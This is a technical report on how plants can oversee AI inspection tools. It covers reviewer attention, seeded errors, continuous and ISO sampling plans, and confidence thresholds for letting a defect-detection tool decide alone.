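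The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast with Siemens. A worker can confirm a missing component by looking at the reference picture, but the radiologists had to choose a category on a graded scale. Grading a deviation is more like rating a mammogram, so evidence that reviewers catch a tool's mistakes on circuit boards is weak evidence that they would catch a wrong deviation grade.

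The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four. Much of the evidence for it came from online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. Studies of experts doing their real work found weaker evidence or none. Dratsch's study of radiologists is a clear exception, though the AI in it was wrong far more often than most plants would tolerate.

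Working conditions also affect how people check AI decisions. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, AI improved overall performance, but reliance on it grew under time pressure. A plant where approving an output takes one click and changing it requires a written justification should expect fewer corrections, especially near the end of a batch that is running late. The plant could reduce the difference in effort by also asking for a reason for a few randomly chosen approvals.

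People may check AI decisions less carefully when the tool is better. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of varying quality. He warns that people who think their AI is very good risk "falling asleep at the wheel" and following it without thinking.

### Rare defects and long shifts

One board in seven was defective in the Siemens experiment, but defects would be much rarer for a person reviewing the parts the tool accepts on the hypothetical line. Of the roughly 9,855 parts accepted each day, five are defective, or about one in 2,000. Before the tool was introduced, inspectors saw one defective part in 200.

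Rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a well-known laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It separated people's ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence they need before they report a target (criterion). When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were no more resistant to the effect than novices.

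The true shift may be smaller, because Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias. Most of the experiments also used targets in 2% to 5% of images, so their results may not carry over exactly to one defect in 2,000. The distinction is still useful to a plant, because if reviewers can see a scratch but have become reluctant to report it, changing their expectations may help more than better lighting. The effect was larger when people got feedback after every image, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target was there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

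Psychologists have long believed that people also miss more the longer they work on a task, as Norman Mackworth reported in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how later researchers debated whether people become less able to distinguish signals or need more evidence before reporting one. Safety rules in some fields now limit how long people may inspect without a break.

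The largest study of people doing their normal work found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. Screening found cancer in 0.8% of the women, close to the hypothetical line's defect rate. The share of cancers caught did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. Experts recalled 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th case, so false alarms fell. The average reading time dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

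Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work. A wartime study of radar operators reported a clear decline and a Norwegian screening study a slight one, while the other two, on radar and airport baggage, found none. The English experts worked without AI and chose their own pace and breaks, which an inspector beside a moving conveyor cannot do. A plant that gives its reviewers similar control has some reason to expect steady performance, but a plant with a paced line should measure catch rates at the start and end of a shift.

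### Who judges first

A plant can have the reviewer judge each part before seeing the tool's output, show the output from the start, or send the reviewer only the parts the tool flags. No study described here compares all three on the same inspection task, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields.

People seem to make better decisions when they form their own judgment before using AI. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, those who attempted a problem alone and then used generative AI outperformed both those who had AI from the start and those who had none. Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who judge first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 for students).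 With a gain of 13.4 points and a loss of 4.8, the advice improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public on a military identification task. After giving their own answer, participants switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

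Having inspectors judge before they see the tool's output takes extra time. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a self-diagnosis experiment, people took 2.7 seconds to make a final decision when the AI confirmed their first answer and 6.0 seconds when it contradicted them. If inspectors on the hypothetical line took as long, they would spend about 7.3 hours a day on 9,700 confirmations and half an hour on the roughly 300 disagreements. The plant could avoid most of that time by showing the tool's output only when it differs from the inspector's judgment.

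Showing the tool's output from the start, as at Siemens, removes that second step. It can also steer the reviewer's search, which helps when the tool is right and hurts when it is wrong, as the chocolate experiment showed.

Reviewing only flagged parts saves the most work. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-mounted camera at a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory that scans each cooker hood and flags suspicious areas for an operator to judge. The time for a quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the hood 82% less often. The detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, which the operator could correct. An operator who looks only at flagged areas cannot catch defects the detector misses.

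This order of work can even add false accepts. On the hypothetical line, reviewers would see about 145 flagged parts a day instead of 10,000. They could clear many of the 100 good ones, but they might also pass some of the 45 defective ones. The Siemens figures imply that workers approved at least 7% of correctly flagged boards with a heatmap and at least 17% without one. At those rates, reviewers would pass three to eight defective parts a day on top of the five the tool misses, for a total of 8 to 13, compared with the 10 that inspectors passed before the tool arrived. Requiring a second check before anyone clears a flagged part would reduce the risk and add little work, because so few parts are flagged.

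### Reading the override rate

A low override rate is ambiguous, so it doesn't by itself justify reducing review. Stockton and colleagues name two possible, nearly opposite responses to it: training reviewers in the tool's limitations, or moving the tool to a higher autonomy stage.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. In the Siemens experiment, the group that overrode the tool less often reviewed its outputs better. The figures imply that workers with only the score changed about 8.5% of the outputs, and about three-quarters of those changes were wrong. Workers with heatmaps changed about 3.8%, and about a third of those changes were wrong.

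*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A factory can do the same if reviewers judge before seeing the AI's result and a panel checks a sample of the changes. The factory should be careful about using override rates to appraise staff. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, making workers' reliance on AI visible to an evaluator reduced the share who matched or beat the AI from 24.7% to 18.5%. Reviewers who think their manager dislikes agreement with the AI may start changing correct outputs.

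### Seeded errors in the tool's output

Seeded defects can resolve the ambiguity if the plant also controls what reviewers see. The plant selects parts it knows are defective, and the software shows an "accept" verdict for each, with a score like those the tool gives good parts. A reviewer who is actually checking the parts will reject many of them.

Suppose two versions of the hypothetical line have the same override rate. On each, reviewers reject four parts a day that the tool accepted, about 0.04% of the accepted parts, and a panel confirms that all four are defective. Over a month, the plant adds 50 seeded errors to each line.

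| | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts the tool accepts per day | 5 | 20 |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Confirmed overrides per day | 4 | 4 |
| Defective parts shipped per day | 1 | 16 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 10 |

The plant can't measure the values in the first, second and fourth rows directly, but it can estimate them from the other two. Dividing the daily overrides by the share of seeds caught gives the number of defective parts the tool accepts each day: 4 / 0.8 = 5 on one line and 4 / 0.2 = 20 on the other. Fifty seeds are enough to tell these lines apart. The 95% interval for the reviewers' catch rate is about 67% to 89% on the first line and 11% to 33% on the second. If we treat the four overrides a day as exact, the tool on the second line accepts between 12 and 36 defective parts a day.

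Without review, each line would ship 4 more defective parts a day. Confirmed overrides therefore measure what the present review contributes. They don't show whether the tool is good enough to use without review, since the first line would then ship 5 defective parts a day in total and the second 20.

The seeds matter even more if reviewers override nothing for a month. If they caught 80% of the seeds, the 95% upper limit on the tool's false accepts would be about four for the whole month (3 / 0.8, by the rule of three). But if they missed nearly all the seeds, the lack of overrides would be worthless as evidence.

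The calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as the tool's real ones. If reviewers on the first line caught 80% of the seeds but only half of the real errors, the tool would be accepting eight defective parts a day instead of five. The best seeds are therefore parts the tool got wrong during the parallel stage. The plant should also seed some false alarms, by showing "reject" for known good parts, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded defect.

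Seeding may also improve reviewers' attention. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners immediately when they have found one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on students searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding known targets, followed by feedback, raised detection of the other rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a reliable increase in false alarms. The improvement seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback.

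The students saw far more seeds than a factory would use. In the first experiment, one image in six was a seed, while 50 seeds a month on the hypothetical line would be about one part in 4,000. Such sparse seeding can measure reviewers' attention but may do little to raise it. If a plant seeds heavily enough to raise detection, the results will overstate how well reviewers perform once the seeding stops. When Becker and colleagues seeded only one of two target letters, detection of the other did not improve, so a plant that seeds only scratches shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at finding cracks.

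## Moving from full review to sampled review

Once a plant knows how often its tool is wrong and how many of those errors its reviewers catch, it can consider checking only a sample of the tool's outputs. Long before AI, statisticians designed sampling plans for factories that wanted to stop inspecting every item from a process that seemed to be running well. A plant can use these plans by treating each of the tool's decisions as an item and each wrong decision as a defect, although some of the plans' assumptions fit an AI tool poorly.

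### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The simplest of these plans is CSP-1, which Harold Dodge published in 1943 in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*. Reviewers check every output until they find i correct ones in a row. They then check only a fraction f of outputs, and return to checking everything as soon as they find an error. Mikami (1956) points out in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that the plan works only with checks that leave the product intact. A plant that has to cut parts open to judge them can't check every part.

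The plan's running cost depends on the tool's error rate, p. Let q = 1 − p, and consider only the outputs that reviewers check, in order. If we cut this sequence after every error, the pieces average 1/p outputs each. A piece starts with at least i correct outputs with probability qⁱ, and only such a piece gets the plant into sampling. On average, it therefore takes 1/qⁱ pieces, or 1/(pqⁱ) checks, to get through one period of full checking and one of sampling. The sampling period accounts for 1/p of those checks, and for each of them (1 − f)/f outputs go unchecked. Dividing the checks by all the outputs gives the share checked:

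F = f / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ)

If reviewers correct every error they find, a share p(1 − F) of all outputs remains wrong.

For a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, with i = 100 and f = 0.1, q¹⁰⁰ is 0.366 and F is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.366), or about 23%. An average cycle has 273 checked outputs and 900 unchecked ones. Nine of the unchecked outputs are wrong, which is 0.77% of all 1,173 outputs. A plant that budgeted for checking 10% of outputs would need more than twice the staff it had planned for, and the checks would remove less than a quarter of the errors.

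The share of wrong outputs that remain after sampled review has a maximum. As the tool gets worse, reviewers spend more time checking every output, so beyond a certain error rate fewer errors get through. With these settings, the maximum is 1.09%, reached when the tool is wrong about 2.1% of the time. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. A plant can use it to promise a certain quality without knowing the tool's error rate.

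Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews CSP-1 and its many successors. The formula above assumes that reviewers replace a wrong output with a correct one. If they only remove it, the formula uses i − 1 instead of i, which makes little difference when i is 100. The formula also assumes an endless series of outputs, but in simulations by Mayureesawan it was a very good approximation for runs of 2,000 items or more. A plant that grades 40 deviations a month would take more than four years to reach 2,000.

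### Reviewers who miss errors

Dodge's promise depends on reviewers catching every error in the outputs they check, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to expect that. If reviewers catch only a share r of those errors, they find errors at the rate pr, which replaces p in the formula for F. The remaining error rate is then p(1 − rF), which includes the errors reviewers missed in checked outputs. *Development, evaluation, and selection of a dodge continuous sampling plan* studies the plan when the correcting step is imperfect.

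This table compares perfect reviewers with reviewers who catch 80%, again with i = 100 and f = 0.1.

| Tool's error rate | Checked, perfect reviewers | Still wrong | Checked, 80% reviewers | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.9% | 0.09% | 10.7% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23.3% | 0.77% | 19.9% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 45.6% | 1.09% | 35.8% | 1.43% |
| 5% | 94.9% | 0.25% | 86.8% | 1.53% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 99.8% | 2.02% |

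Reviewers' lapses hardly matter when the tool is good, because nearly all the remaining errors are in outputs that nobody checked. But reviewers miss a fifth of the errors even when they check everything, so with a bad tool the share of wrong outputs keeps rising with the tool's error rate instead of peaking. A plant should measure r with seeded errors before quoting Dodge's limit to a customer.

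Reviewers' false alarms can also lead to unnecessary checking. The inspectors on the hypothetical line wrongly reject 2% of good parts. If each of those rejections counted as an error by the tool, few runs of 100 would be free of apparent errors, and the inspectors would end up checking 47% of the accepted parts instead of 10%. Almost all the extra work would come from their own mistakes, so an expert should confirm an apparent error before it sends the plant back to full checking.

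### Rare defects

The plan works much less well when defects are rare. On the hypothetical line, the tool accepts about 9,855 parts a day, of which 5 are defective. A run of 100 accepted parts has no defects 95% of the time, so a clean run is almost no evidence that the tool is good. Even if the tool stopped recognising defects and accepted all 50 defective parts a day, a run of 100 would be clean 60% of the time, and reviewers who catch 80% of defects would find no defects in the run 67% of the time.

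When sampling starts, a 10% sample includes a defective part about every two days, and the reviewers catch one about every two and a half days. Shipments then contain about 4.6 defective parts a day, compared with 5 if no parts were reviewed.

A longer run without errors is better evidence. With the tool as it is, these reviewers would have a 30% chance of finding no defects in 3,000 consecutive accepted parts. That chance falls to 9% if the tool misses twice as many defects, and to almost zero if it misses them all. But if a run this long were required, every error found in sampling would lead to at least seven hours of full checking on a line that runs day and night. Reviewers would check 27% of accepted parts on average, and 3.9 defective parts a day would still go out.

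Testing the tool with seeded defects is a better way to decide when sampling may begin than waiting for natural defects. A test that allows no misses needs 300 seeded defects to put an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. CSP-1 suits tools with an error rate near 1%. A tool that reads handwritten batch records is more likely to have that rate than one that looks for cracks.

### Choosing the sampling fraction

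A 10% sample on the hypothetical line takes about 2,500 checks for each defective part that reviewers catch. At five cents a check, each catch costs $125. If a false accept costs the plant more than that, beyond the cost of replacing the part, the plant should check every accepted part. If a false accept costs less, even checking a sample isn't worth the money.

This is an example of a general result that Hryniewicz describes. When the error rate is constant and costs rise in proportion to the number of items, the cheapest policy is to check either everything or nothing, depending on whether the error rate is above or below the "break-even quality", the rate at which a check costs as much as it saves. Sampling makes economic sense only when the error rate may cross that level. Hryniewicz concludes that the main purpose of a sample is to confirm that a process is still good and to show quickly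 when it has deteriorated. For an AI tool, too, a sample mostly provides information, and it should not reassure anyone that people are still catching the tool's mistakes.

The sampling fraction should therefore depend on how quickly the plant needs to notice a change. Dodge suggested a rule for this. The plant picks an unacceptable error rate, p₁, and a number of outputs, N, within which it wants to find at least one error if the tool suddenly becomes that bad. It then makes f large enough that the chance of finding none is at most α. With imperfect reviewers, the condition is:

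(1 − f × r × p₁)ᴺ ≤ α

For α = 5%, f is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors reviewers would catch if they checked all N outputs. The following fractions would be enough on the hypothetical line if reviewers caught 80% of errors.

| Defective parts accepted per day after the change | To catch one within a day | To catch one within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 15% | 2.1% |
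| 50 | 7.5% | 1.1% |

In the right-hand column, a plant that lets through 25 defective parts a day and takes a week to notice will have shipped about 175 of them. It may be simpler to choose the sample size by first deciding how many defective parts the plant can tolerate. With f = 0.1 and r = 0.8, reviewers catch one defective part in 12.5, so an average of 11.5 get through before the first catch, and one time in 20 at least 36 do. These numbers don't depend on how bad the tool has become, because a worse tool only lets the same number through in less time. If 36 defective brake components would be a disaster, a 10% sample is too small, however well the tool did in testing.

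At low volumes, the rule saves little review work. Suppose a plant grades 40 deviations a month and wants to notice within a month if the tool starts getting 10% of them wrong. It would have to check 72% of the grades if its reviewers catch every error, and 90% if they catch 80% of errors. It might as well keep full review, which at that volume is less than two reports a day.

The main standard for continuous sampling, the US military's MIL-STD-1235C, offers sampling fractions from 1/2 to 1/200. A plant chooses one based on how many units it makes in an interval of at most one day. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes plans from an earlier version of that standard, one of which is for short production runs and uses a smaller i. These tables are a reasonable starting point, but the calculation above is more useful for an AI tool because it includes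 the reviewers' catch rate.

### After a sampled error

Hryniewicz calls the immediate return to full checking the weakest point of CSP-1. The amount of inspection keeps changing, so the plant has to reorganise its staff each time. Later plans use other responses to a defect.

| Plan | What reviewers do after a sampled error |
|---|---|
| CSP-1 | Check everything |
| CSP-2 | Keep sampling, but check everything if another error turns up within the next k items |
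| CSP-3 | Check the next four items, and check everything if any of them is wrong; otherwise continue as in CSP-2 |
| CSP-4 | Reject the whole group of 1/f items that the sampled one came from, then check everything |
| CSP-5 | Check the rest of that group, then check everything |
| Multi-level | Go back to the previous, higher sampling fraction |

CSP-2 tolerates an isolated error, which suits a tool known to make a few a day, but it gives poor protection if the tool suddenly gets much worse. The four extra checks in CSP-3 take little effort and help show whether an error is part of a series. If the tool is also wrong about a fifth of the neighbouring parts, four checks have a 59% chance of including at least one of those errors.

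*Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) introduced CSP-4 and CSP-5, the only plans in the table that deal with outputs already accepted. This matters more for an AI tool than for a machine that makes occasional random errors, because a static model tends to repeat its mistake on similar parts. With a 10% sample, the group in CSP-5 is only ten parts, an arbitrary number if the cause was a new supplier's darker rubber. Reviewers should instead recheck every part that shares the suspected cause, starting from the last time they know the tool handled such parts correctly. To make this possible, the plant needs to keep the images and lot numbers, and preferably the parts.

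A multi-level plan is probably the most practical way to reduce checking. Reviewers might check half the outputs, then a quarter, then a tenth, moving down only after a run without errors at each level. After each error, they go back one level or, in a stricter version, to full checking.

A plan by the Russian statistician Belyaev guards against tools reaching sampling by luck. Each check reduces the number of outputs left to review before sampling, and each error adds i to that number. With i = 100, a tool that is wrong at least 1% of the time adds required checks faster than reviewers can complete them, so in the long run it stays under full review. MIL-STD-1235C has a simpler safeguard. If full checking reaches a set number of items without a long enough run of correct ones, the plant must suspend inspection and correct the process. Without such a limit, a tool with a 5% error rate would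 need about 3,400 outputs on average to produce 100 correct ones in a row, so the plant would in effect return to full review without deciding to.

The rule for ending sampling should depend on how much harm a missed defect can do. A missed crack can injure someone, so one confirmed case could end sampling for that product until somebody has found the cause. For scratches, which don't injure anyone, sampling could continue until the misses reach a set number. The plant should write down both rules before sampling begins, because after a bad week people will be tempted to call the latest error an exception.

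### Switching rules and skip-lot sampling

Many plants already use rules of this kind for deliveries from suppliers. The most familiar are in *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also known as ISO 2859-1, which is the first revision by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) since 1999. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The numbers depend on the acceptance quality limit, which is the worst tolerable quality level. According to ISO's final draft, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the rules also apply to data, records and administrative procedures, so a month of graded deviations could be treated as a lot.

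The results of recent lots determine how strictly the inspector samples the next one. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the rules as follows.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inspection | Tightened inspection | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened inspection | Normal inspection | 5 consecutive lots pass |
| Tightened inspection | No more sampling | 5 lots fail under tightened inspection |
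| Normal inspection | Reduced inspection | A score based on recent results reaches 30 |
| Reduced inspection | Normal inspection | 1 lot fails |

For an AI tool, "no more sampling" would mean returning to full review until someone fixes the tool. It takes much longer to qualify for reduced review than to lose it, which is sensible.

These rules don't react to every error, so they handle rare defects better than CSP-1 but respond slowly to moderate deterioration in the tool. Suppose reviewers on the hypothetical line treat each day's accepted parts as a lot, check 1,000 of them and pass the lot if they find at most two defective parts. (These limits are invented and don't come from ISO's tables.) At the tool's current error rate, fewer than one lot in 100 would fail. If the tool began to accept 25 defective parts a day, about a third of the lots would fail, and there would be a 52% chance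 of at least two failures in the first five days. At 50 a day, that chance would be 99%.

ISO intends the scheme for lots from one producer and one production process, and requires separate treatment for each. The nearest equivalent for an AI tool is one software version used on one product at one site. A retrained model is a new process, so its record should start from zero, even if the previous version performed well.

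One aim of the ISO scheme is to use the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots to make producers improve. With an AI tool, that pressure can only affect the engineers or the supplier responsible for it, so the contract or the plant's own procedures should hold them accountable for failed lots.

The 2026 edition adds skip-lot sampling. After ten lots in a row meet the criteria, inspectors check two randomly chosen lots in every five and accept the rest without inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* describes the general idea as CSP-1 applied to batches instead of items. ISO reserves skip-lot sampling for producers with a satisfactory quality assurance system and products that have qualified for it.

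Skip-lot sampling is a poor choice for AI tools whose errors are concentrated in particular lots. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of the parts it accepts in one lot, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. Inspecting 100 parts in two lots out of five gives a 39% chance of catching at least one error. Inspecting 40 parts in every lot takes the same amount of work and gives an 80% chance. Skipping lots makes sense mainly when inspecting each lot has a high fixed cost, such as a trip to a warehouse.

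A plant can save work when reviewing batches of records by taking the sample in two steps. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies this method, called double sampling, to batches of labelled data. For example, reviewers might check 40 records from a large batch, accept the batch if all 40 are correct, reject it if three or more are wrong, and otherwise check another 40. If 1% of the records are wrong, they would check 53 on average instead of 80.

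### Which outputs to check

The formulas require every output to have the same chance of being in the sample. Hryniewicz lists three ways to achieve this: choosing each item with probability f, taking one at random from every group of 1/f items, or taking every nth item. The last is the easiest to organise but can produce a biased sample on a production line. If a mould has ten cavities and parts leave it in a fixed order, every tenth part comes from the same cavity, and reviewers will never see parts from the other nine.

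In a stratified sample, the plant divides the outputs by product, shift or machine and draws a random sample from each group, so that no small group is left out by chance. If each group gets its proportional share, this catches no more errors on average than a simple random sample of the same size. For example, if a product comes in runs of 20 parts, a 10% simple random sample misses a whole run 12% of the time, while a 10% sample stratified by run includes two parts from every run.

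A risk-weighted sample concentrates on outputs that are more likely to be wrong. *Smart Active Sampling to enhance Quality Assurance Efficiency* (2022) describes how models that monitor production data for departures from normal behaviour can speed up the response to defects. The tool's own scores can also guide the sample. Suppose 500 of the parts accepted each day on the hypothetical line have a score close to the limit and contain three of the five defective parts, while the other 9,355 contain two. If reviewers check 1,000 parts a day and miss no defects, a random sample finds about one defective part every two days. Checking all 500 borderline parts and 500 of the others finds about three a day.

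That is six times as many for the same work, but the results are easy to misread. Three defective parts in 1,000 checks would suggest about 30 in the day's production, when there are only five. To correct for this, each defective part found among the 9,355 must count as about 19, because reviewers checked only one in 19 of them, while each borderline one counts once. The corrected daily estimate is only about a tenth more precise than the one from a random sample, so the main benefit of risk weighting is that it catches more errors.

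It can also delay the discovery of a new kind of error. If the tool gives high scores to parts with a defect that is new to it, those parts will be among the 9,355, where reviewers now check 5% instead of 10%, so finding the first one takes about twice as long. A plant should keep a random sample of confident decisions large enough to satisfy Dodge's rule and use the remaining review time for the doubtful ones.

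### Why checking only rejected parts is not enough

Some plants have people re-inspect only the parts the tool rejects. This keeps good parts from being scrapped, and it needs few people because there are few rejects. But it provides no information about false accepts, because reviewers never see the parts the tool accepts.

On the hypothetical line, the tool rejects 45 defective parts and about 100 good ones a day. If the process made 95 defective parts a day and the tool missed 50 of them, the rejects would look the same, so reviewers could check every reject correctly for a year and still not detect the missed defects.

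The pile of rejected parts can even be misleading. If the tool stops recognising dents, it rejects fewer parts, the reviewers have less to do, and the plant's reported defect rate falls, so everyone may conclude that production has improved. Deviation records pose the same problem if reviewers read only those the tool grades as serious, because they never see a serious event that it graded as minor.

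Retraining can make the tool miss more defects. If the only corrected examples are rejected parts that turned out to be good, the tool learns which of its alarms were false but nothing about the defects it missed. It will probably then raise fewer alarms, both false and correct. The next review of rejected parts will show fewer false alarms, which looks like an improvement. Seeded defects or a random sample of accepted parts would show whether the tool was also missing more defects.

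### When errors come in clusters

CSP-1 assumes that the process is in statistical control, which Derman and colleagues define as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. An AI tool's errors can easily violate both conditions. If a new bottle reflects light in an unfamiliar way, the tool may be wrong about most of the bottles in that delivery and right about everything before and after. A run of 100 similar parts without an error is therefore weak evidence that the tool will judge different parts correctly.

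The plan can perform better when errors are clustered. With f = 0.1, i = 100 and perfect reviewers, a tool that is wrong 1% of the time leaves 0.77% of outputs wrong if its errors are spread evenly. If all 100 errors in every 10,000 outputs instead fall within a stretch of 500, an average of nine get through before reviewers catch one and return to full checking, which catches the rest. Only 0.09% of outputs then remain wrong. With reviewers who catch 80% of errors, about 29 get through, or 0.29%, still far below the 0.84% in the table.

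Sampled review is dangerous when the tool's error rate changes with the amount of checking. In the worst case, every output is correct while reviewers check everything and wrong while they sample. Each cycle then has 100 correct outputs under full checking and an average of ten wrong ones under sampling, of which reviewers catch only the last. On average, nine of every 110 outputs remain wrong, or 8.2%, compared with a maximum of 1.09% when errors are independent. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that, even without statistical control, the plan guarantees a limit on the share of outputs that remain wrong, though a different limit from Dodge's. That limit is (1/f − 1) / (1/f + i), where f is the fraction of outputs sampled and i is the number of consecutive correct outputs required before sampling begins.

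Critics consider this limit unrealistic. Hryniewicz cites a proof that it describes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. But ordinary habits can push a plant some way towards it. Engineers may clean the lenses and adjust the lamps only during the full-review period. The full review may take place on the day shift and the sampling at night. A supplier may install an update a week after the tool has qualified. To guard against this, a plant can require clean results from every shift and product before it reduces checking, and return to full review after any change to the software or the camera.

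The last assumption is that reviewers promptly correct the errors they find. Sampling parts after they have shipped leaves the share of wrong outputs at p. Suppose the tool suddenly accepted all 50 defective parts a day. Reviewers who checked a 10% sample without delay, and caught 80% of the defective parts in it, would catch the first after about six hours. If they worked through the sample a day late, another 50 defective parts would have gone through by then. Holding each day's parts until the sample results are in would prevent this, but would require keeping a day's stock on hand.

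Changing the sampling fraction doesn't help if reviewers miss the same errors as the tool. At the packaging site where a tool graded every deviation medium or low, a person already approved each grade. The reviewers' catch rate for that error was close to zero, and at r = 0 the share of wrong outputs stays at p whether they check one grade in ten or all of them. Someone found the pattern by comparing several months of grades. A plant that samples records should also review the tool's results in bulk, by site and by product, because a site with no serious deviations in half a year is suspicious even if each grade looks plausible.

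## Letting the tool decide alone within limits

Under sampled review, a person checks a random sample of the tool's outputs. A plant can also grant autonomy case by case, letting the tool decide cases that meet a confidence threshold and leaving the rest to people. Ng calls this partial automation, and computer scientists also call it selective prediction.

*Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Yoon and Kang, 2026) applies a version of this approach to computer chip manufacturing. It uses a model's uncertainty to choose between classifying a silicon wafer automatically and sending it to a process engineer. It also adds a middle option, because doubt between two related defect types is more informative to an engineer than doubt spread over unrelated ones.

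### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe such an arrangement. Coverage is the share of cases the tool decides, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. If c is the confidence score and t the threshold:

coverage = P(c ≥ t)

selective risk = P(the tool is wrong, given c ≥ t)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines both measures and warns that accuracy on the cases a tool decides alone means little unless coverage, the share of cases it decides, is reported too. A tool that decided only one easy case a day could be right every time and still save almost no work.

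The table gives invented results for applying four thresholds to the parts the tool accepts each day on the hypothetical line. Parts below the threshold go to a person.

| Threshold | Accepted without review | Coverage | Defective parts among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,855 | 100% | 5 | 0.051% |
| Low | 9,355 | 95% | 2 | 0.021% |
| Medium | 7,855 | 80% | 1 | 0.013% |
| High | 4,855 | 49% | 1 | 0.021% |

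The first 500 checks keep three defective parts out of the automatic stream. The next 1,500 keep out one more, and the last 3,000 keep out none, because the tool is highly confident that the remaining defective part is good. Selective risk rises at the high threshold because the same single error is spread over fewer parts. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the total risk over all the cases a model decides from the risk per case decided. Customers are affected by the total, but a specification may state a rate, so a plant should say which one it is limiting.

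Models make confident errors often enough that a confidence threshold can't be the only safeguard. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) examined used car parts and other components that a model had judged with high confidence, including some it got wrong. It suggests that the model may not recognise a pattern of wear, or may have learned to treat a surface irregularity as a defect even though it is harmless on a new part.

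### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of its outputs with scores near 0.9 are correct. Not every tool is calibrated. Badly calibrated scores can still be useful, because a threshold works as long as most errors have low scores, but the plant can't infer the error rate from the scores.

The plant has to measure the tool's error rate on cases that have reference decisions and that the developers did not use for training. It calculates coverage and selective risk at each possible threshold on this calibration set and chooses a threshold. It then tests that threshold once, on different cases.

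### RobustDefect-LLM

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, show that a cautious threshold may leave the tool little work. They trained a network to sort images of steel surfaces into six types of defect, and it correctly classified 268 of 270 images it had not seen (99.3%). Their system acts on a classification automatically only if the confidence is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the second most likely type by at least 0.10. They fixed both limits before the test.

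| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Classified correctly | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 12 | Person |
| 0.60 to below 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 223 | Person |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 93.1% | 33 | Tool |

People would therefore get 14 + 223 = 237 images, or 87.78%, and the tool would decide the other 33, or 12.22%. The second limit made no difference, since the four images that failed it also had confidence below 0.90. (The paper also gives 87.78% as the network's accuracy on slightly degraded images, which is a coincidence.)

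Both errors were among the images that went to people, but this is weaker evidence for the threshold than it seems. With 88% of images going to people, both errors would have ended up there 77% of the time even if the confidence scores had been random. Both errors were also among the 14 images with the lowest confidence scores, which is more convincing because it would happen by chance about once in 400 tests.

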